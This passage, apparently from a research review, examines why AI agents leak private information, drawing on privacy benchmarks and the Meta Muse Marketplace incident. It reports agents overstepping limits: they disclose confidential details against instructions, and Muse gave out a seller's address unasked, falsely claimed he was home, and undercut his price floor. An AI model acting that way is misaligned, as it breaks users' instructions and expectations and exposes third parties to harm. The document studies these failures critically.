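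An agent may act as if it had to choose between protecting privacy and being helpful. *CI-Work* (2026) found that when users pressed workplace agents to be thorough, privacy violations nearly doubled, yet the agents delivered less of the information the recipients needed.

In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), adding just two "recommended" fields to a form raised from 2.4% to 58% the share of runs in which an agent sent a detail the service didn't need. For sensitive details such as health conditions and social security numbers, the share rose from 1.9% to 24%. Stressing urgency changed the benchmark's overall success rate by only about one percentage point. The agents seem to have responded more to empty fields than to urgency, much as most shoppers in the Berlin experiment answered whatever Luci asked.

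*Trilemma* (2026) provides the best evidence for a real trade-off, because it puts honesty, confidentiality and task completion in conflict. Although they were told not to disclose personal information, 41 of 135 agents revealed a preference not to work with a colleague called Bob, which they knew from private messages. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 of these agents and found that they recognised the risk, but each disclosed the preference when it met a procedural obstacle, such as a coin flip, an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question. In PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 similarly noted a confidentiality warning in its reasoning but read the protected information anyway.

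The agents in these cases considered privacy in their reasoning, so neglect can't explain why they disclosed the information. The cases show that agents will sometimes give up privacy when a task forces a choice, but not how often ordinary work forces one.

*PrivacySkills* (2026) could help to separate these explanations. It keeps the task and the available data the same while independently varying the pressure on the agent, such as a deadline or a user who can't reply, and the privacy guidance, which can be an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source or a label showing how intrusive each source is. If pressure led to more intrusive choices even when the agent had the label, that would suggest a trade-off. If the label alone made the agent more careful, it had probably been overlooking how intrusive its choices were. The design covers where an agent gets information, so a researcher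 would have to adapt it to study what the agent sends.

### How far limited attention carries over

The agents in Privacy in Action resemble the survey respondents who forgot that a card company sees their purchases. Both had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until prompted. Making privacy information prominent can be enough to change people's purchases. PrivacyChecker similarly had a large effect on agents without teaching the model any norms, which is close to what the limited-attention account predicts.

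Ordinary reminders have been much less effective. General privacy instructions barely changed leakage in PrivacyFlow's tests. In a trial with 13 shoppers' requests, Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, and its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. That instruction didn't mention privacy, and 13 requests are too few to rely on, but the result gives reason not to assume that any reminder helps. PrivacyPeek's more specific instruction, which told agents about categories of unneeded data, cut GPT-5.1's over-collection from 20.6% of cases to 11.8%.

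Bounded rationality includes both failing to think of something and lacking the capacity to work it out, and the evidence on agents fits the first better. Without PrivacyChecker, Qwen3-8B leaked in 43.2% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 39.8% with it off, so extra reasoning didn't help by itself. With PrivacyChecker, Qwen3-14B leaked less with reasoning on (11.8%) than off (15.9%), which suggests that extra reasoning helps when something directs it to privacy.

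The parallel with overload has some support. Wang, Yu and colleagues converted PrivacyLens cases into live tasks with working email and notes, and the leakage rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 26.3%. In one case, after failed and repeated searches, the agent had found a confidential strategy document but not the public presentation it should have used. A simpler search tool produced cleaner runs and more careful messages. However, failing to find the right document is a different problem from having too much to read.

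Adding a third tool raised o3's leakage from 24.3% to 28.6% in a version with two communicating agents. But the three-tool test used only 36 new cases, so the difference amounts to one or two leaks. In PrivacyFlow's benchmark, where material accumulates from task to task, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 9.6% to 12.4% of steps at every position in the sequence, so any steady rise was small.

*Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) reports that models reason less well about privacy as their input grows, and offers a mechanical explanation. Language models combine information from earlier text using weights that add up to one. If every word had equal weight, 20 relevant words would receive 2% of the total in a text of 1,000 words and 0.02% in a text of 100,000. Models can offset this by giving relevant words more weight, so length alone doesn't determine how well they do. Engineers call this weighting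 "attention", but it has little in common with a person's limited time and effort. Both lead to a similar prediction, so the same test of task load would apply to either.

Present bias can help explain why people disclose information they want to keep private, but it doesn't apply to agents, because an agent doesn't suffer the later harm. An agent that puts the manager's request ahead of Maria's embarrassment is favouring the manager over Maria, even if the choice looks short-sighted.

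This difference also affects the remedy. People who know they will be tempted can commit themselves in advance, but nothing enforced the promises that AgentTell's agents wrote down, and they mostly failed. PrivacyPeek recommends limiting which records and fields an agent can access. If the calendar tool had returned only the times of Maria's appointments, the agent couldn't have told the team why the meeting was moving, whatever it had overlooked.

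## By whose norms an agent's disclosure counts as a breach

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, deal with the buyers. Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Within a day, the buyer turned up outside Robb's house late at night, and Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the incident for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

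Muse's job included giving out an address, since anyone collecting the keyboard would need one. Robb had put the pickup address in his Marketplace profile and had granted Muse "always allow" permissions when he first connected it. But he had assumed that it would check with him before accepting offers or sharing the address. The disclosure was a breach judged by what Robb expected, but probably not by what he permitted. If it wasn't a breach, there is no gap between privacy values and behaviour to explain.

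### What the user authorised

In contextual integrity terms, most of this information flow was ordinary. A seller gave a buyer an address so that the buyer could collect something. The problem was the transmission principle, because sellers usually give out their address after agreeing to be at home at a certain time, and Robb hadn't agreed to anything.

David Singleton of Meta responded that the company had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this didn't explain Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped. Robb later learned that the disclosure was due to the "always allow" permissions.

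On Martin's social-contract view, the test is what reasonable people would agree to, so a click on "always allow" doesn't settle the matter. Few sellers would knowingly let an agent invite strangers to their home without telling the seller. Meta had also given users reason to expect a warning by promising in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent "checks with the person before sensitive actions like sending an email". A Marketplace message containing a home address is surely sensitive, even though it isn't an email. But Meta also advertises that Muse can negotiate for people, and an agent that asked about every message would save them little work. Most plausibly, Muse broke a reasonable expectation while staying within its permissions.

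Two of Muse's other mistakes are easier to judge. It told the buyer that Robb was there when he wasn't, which would have been wrong even if he had approved the pickup. For another item, it suggested he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. That went against an explicit instruction, so we can call it a failure without a theory of norms.

The case doesn't show that Muse contradicted itself, because nobody had asked it whether sharing the address would be acceptable. A fair judgement question would have to mention both the permission and Robb's failure to confirm the pickup. If a researcher asked only whether a stranger should get someone's home address, a model could reasonably say no and still be reasonable in later sending the address to a buyer whose visit the seller had approved. A test could wrongly record that as a contradiction.

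### Does approval mean consent?

An obvious way to prevent leaks is to have users approve each message before the agent sends it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested how well people catch leaks this way. They gave each of 300 Americans one of six cases from PrivacyLens, such as posting about an upcoming trip or replying to a mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message, then read an agent's draft and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good.

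The researchers chose cases in which the agent's draft included every detail that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive. They didn't mention privacy until participants had made their choice. Participants then read a description of who would learn what about whom, and rated how harmful it would be to disclose each detail.

On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they rated as harmful. Their final choices disclosed 55.0%, because 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. The 55.0% figure includes "both are good" as approval of the agent's draft, which is reasonable if the agent will send its draft unless someone objects. The figure falls to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's draft are counted as approving it.

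Zhang and colleagues placed only 85 participants (28.3%) in the group that noticed the leak and rejected the agent's draft because of it. Most of the others judged the drafts by qualities such as tone and wording, even when they chose the more private one. Yet 63.7% of all participants said they would rather review an agent's message than have it sent automatically.

People who chose the leakier draft weren't thinking about privacy, so their choice is little evidence that they valued a well-written message more than their privacy. The researchers had drawn attention to privacy just before people rated the harm, which may have made the details seem more harmful. Nobody's real information was at stake either. The rise to 55.0% also depends on the cases, because a more careful agent would have left people with fewer leaks to miss. The study is still good evidence that approving a message doesn't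 mean accepting everything it discloses.

### Learning what one user allows

An agent could learn what its user normally allows and ask only when it can't tell. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* that constant requests for permission wear people out until they stop paying attention. General norms don't settle what a particular user would allow. Giving a restaurant a phone number to book a table is generally acceptable, but some users would refuse.

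The ARIEL system checks whether a user's earlier decision implies an answer to a new request. Suppose a user once let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, and the same bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Someone who approved the more sensitive disclosure should also approve the less sensitive one, so ARIEL shares the partial number. A language model first sorts the details of past requests into levels, for example by how sensitive the information is, and places the new request among them. A fixed rule then determines whether an old decision carries over. If none does, ARIEL asks the user.

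Flemings and colleagues tested this on data about smart-home assistants and education, using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users' past decisions predicted their preferences much better than general norms did. For requests that users would approve, ARIEL reduced the error by up to 40.6% compared with having a model judge directly from the past decisions. The error is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's approvals that were correct with the share of correct approvals it found. A reduction of that size would raise an F1 score of 0.80, for example, to about 0.88.

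The method assumes that past approvals reflect what the user wants. Robb's "always allow" was also an approval, and a system that relied on it could send his address to every later buyer. In the gift-card experiment, the card a shopper started with strongly affected which one she ended up with. A record of such choices would partly reflect how someone had presented the options, and an agent that relied on it could indefinitely repeat a choice that resulted from the presentation rather than from what the user wanted.

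ARIEL is also designed for requests about the user's own data. But an agent often handles other people's information, and a user's willingness to share it is a poor guide to whether the agent should.

### What other people can expect

Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a user's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". On the social-contract view, those people have an understanding with the user, and connecting an agent doesn't change it. The user can't give the agent authority that the user doesn't have. If the manager had explicitly told the agent to mention Maria's chemotherapy, the email would still have been a breach, although the manager would have been more to blame than the agent.

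The norm therefore can't depend only on what the user wants. One alternative is to ask people who are neither the user nor the person the information is about. *PrivacyAlign* reports 3,516 judgements from 599 such people on 1,350 pairs of messages, each pair written by models for the same task. For each pair, participants read a short story, the user's instruction and both messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the message they preferred, and explained why. They then saw an automatic summary of the details in each message and could revise their answers.

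A user's instruction can separate necessary sharing from a leak. In one task, an aid worker asked an agent to email a United Nations logistics officer a list of households that needed extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The officer needed these details to do the job, but Claude Opus 4.7 also included medical notes about malnutrition, which the officer didn't need and the aid worker hadn't asked for. In another task, the user told the agent to give only a general reason for an absence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed details of a safehouse and police protection.

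The researchers measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance column in the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
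| Which message is better | 78.1% | about 44% | 0.606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | about 51% | 0.558 |
| Whether a message omits something needed | 75.8% | about 72% | 0.120 |

People agreed fairly well about leaks but barely more than chance about omissions. The researchers attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity, since participants marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages. That explains the high chance agreement, but observed agreement was only about three percentage points higher. The participants hadn't seen the emails and records the agent worked from, so they could hardly know what it had left out.

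People probably agree less about leaks in everyday messages than they did in this study. The researchers kept only pairs of messages in which three models all agreed that at least one message leaked, and in which most of the models preferred the same message. Even in these fairly clear cases, two people disagreed more than a fifth of the time about whether a message leaked. The researchers acknowledge that some of these disagreements may reflect legitimate differences over privacy rather than error. All the participants were fluent in English, so the results may miss the norms of other communities.

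### Training on people's judgements

The researchers then used these judgements to train three small open models. For each task, each model wrote four messages, and a second copy of it compared them in pairs. The second copy could read what people had said about two earlier messages for the same task. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the ones that won. The table shows the results on 200 tasks not used in training.

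| Model | Leaked, before and after | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% | 19.1% → 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 40.8% | 49.4% → 51.9% | 18.9% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 48.8% | 13.3% → 28.1% |

Leakage fell by a third to a half. The omission rate hardly changed for two of the models, so they weren't just saying less, but Qwen3-8B omitted more. In another version, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on people's preferences and leak labels but not on their omission labels. Agents trained with this evaluator also leaked less, but all three omitted something needed in about 60% of messages. An agent's behavior after training therefore depends on whether the standard includes people's need for information as well as their wish to withhold it.

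Even after training, the small models failed in one way or the other on about two-thirds of tasks or more. GPT-5.5 did best among the larger models, leaking in 23.3% of its messages, and in 14.5% when a prompt told it to protect privacy. It was also one of the two models that scored the messages, so its real leak rate may be higher. The privacy prompt reduced leakage by 8 to 14 percentage points in all six leading models tested, a larger effect than general privacy instructions had in PrivacyLens or PrivacyFlow.

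The study measured what the models sent but not which disclosures they judged acceptable. Training may have changed their judgements as well as their messages, so we can't tell whether it narrowed the gap between the two.

### Do models repeat their developers' rules?

Developers also write norms for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Privacy was one of the sixteen values that Chiu and colleagues drew from principles the two companies had published. A model that calls privacy important may therefore be repeating what its developer trained it to say, which could be one reason models' answers about privacy are so alike.

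A privacy value that a model repeats from a training document can still predict its behaviour, because the same training could shape both what the model says and what it discloses. A developer could test this by changing one privacy rule, such as whether an agent may share a user's location with family members, and training a new version of the model on it. If the model's answers and disclosures both changed, the stated value would be informative about its behaviour. If only the answers changed, the model would have learned to describe the rule without following it.

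Written rules also leave much to interpretation. Meta promises that Muse checks before taking sensitive actions and gives emails and purchases as examples, so a model could endorse the rule and still not apply it to a Marketplace message that includes a home address.

An agent's behaviour isn't always evidence of the model's values. According to Meta, a separate "Sentinel" agent has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed. If a secret isn't disclosed, the Sentinel may have blocked it, and if an address is disclosed, both agents have let it through. A test of whether stated values predict disclosure would need to record what the model tried to send before any such check.

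### Are the benchmarks' norms too crude?

Critics object that many benchmarks reduce the procedure of contextual integrity to a list of details an agent must not mention. *PrivacyAlign* criticises tests that search messages for listed words, and also measures how much language models disagree as scorers. When four leading models judged the same messages for leaks, their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.47. It rose to 0.71 when they could read people's judgements of other messages for the same task. An agent's leakage rate can therefore depend a good deal on which model scores it.

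Zhang and colleagues object that PrivacyLens counts any mention of a labelled type of information as a leak, no matter how vague the mention is or what the user thinks of it. The table compares two ways of scoring the drafts people wrote themselves, with 50 people in each case.

| Case | Sensitive information | Disclosed, of details the person rated harmful | Disclosed, of details PrivacyLens labels sensitive |
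|---|---|---|---|
| Update to colleagues | The user's financial hardship | 42% | 57% |
| Post about a trip | The user's travel plans | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Helping a friend get a job | Another candidate's trauma | 3% | 5% |
| Therapist's public post | A patient's recovery | 21% | 38.5% |
| Reply to a mother | Confidential work | 3% | 11% |
| Book editor's public post | Inside information about a release | 2% | 23% |
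| Average | | 15.7% | 26.5% |

People disclosed about a quarter of the details that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive, and they saw no harm in sharing many of the ones they disclosed. If the user's own view is the right standard, the labels overstate how often people, and presumably agents, disclose something they shouldn't.

The labels and the participants' ratings differ most in the cases of the book editor and the therapist, where the information wasn't the user's to give away. A therapist who sees no harm in posting about a patient's recovery still owes that patient confidentiality. Participants rated harm, not whether they had the right to share. In these cases the general norm is a better standard than the user's opinion, and the labels look more accurate than the ratings. The argument for using the user's opinion is stronger for the update to colleagues, because people are normally entitled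 to tell others about their own money troubles. Even there, participants disclosed 42% of the details they rated as harmful, so what people choose to write isn't a perfect guide to what they want either.

Defenders of the benchmarks can also reply that a model contradicts itself if it calls a disclosure unacceptable and then makes it, even if most people would have been happy with the message. This reply works only if the model judged the same disclosure it later made, with the same instruction and permissions. PrivacyLens comes close to meeting this condition, because its models judged and acted on the same unfinished record. Its evidence of contradiction therefore holds up even where people would dispute its labels, but its leakage rates depend on those labels being right.
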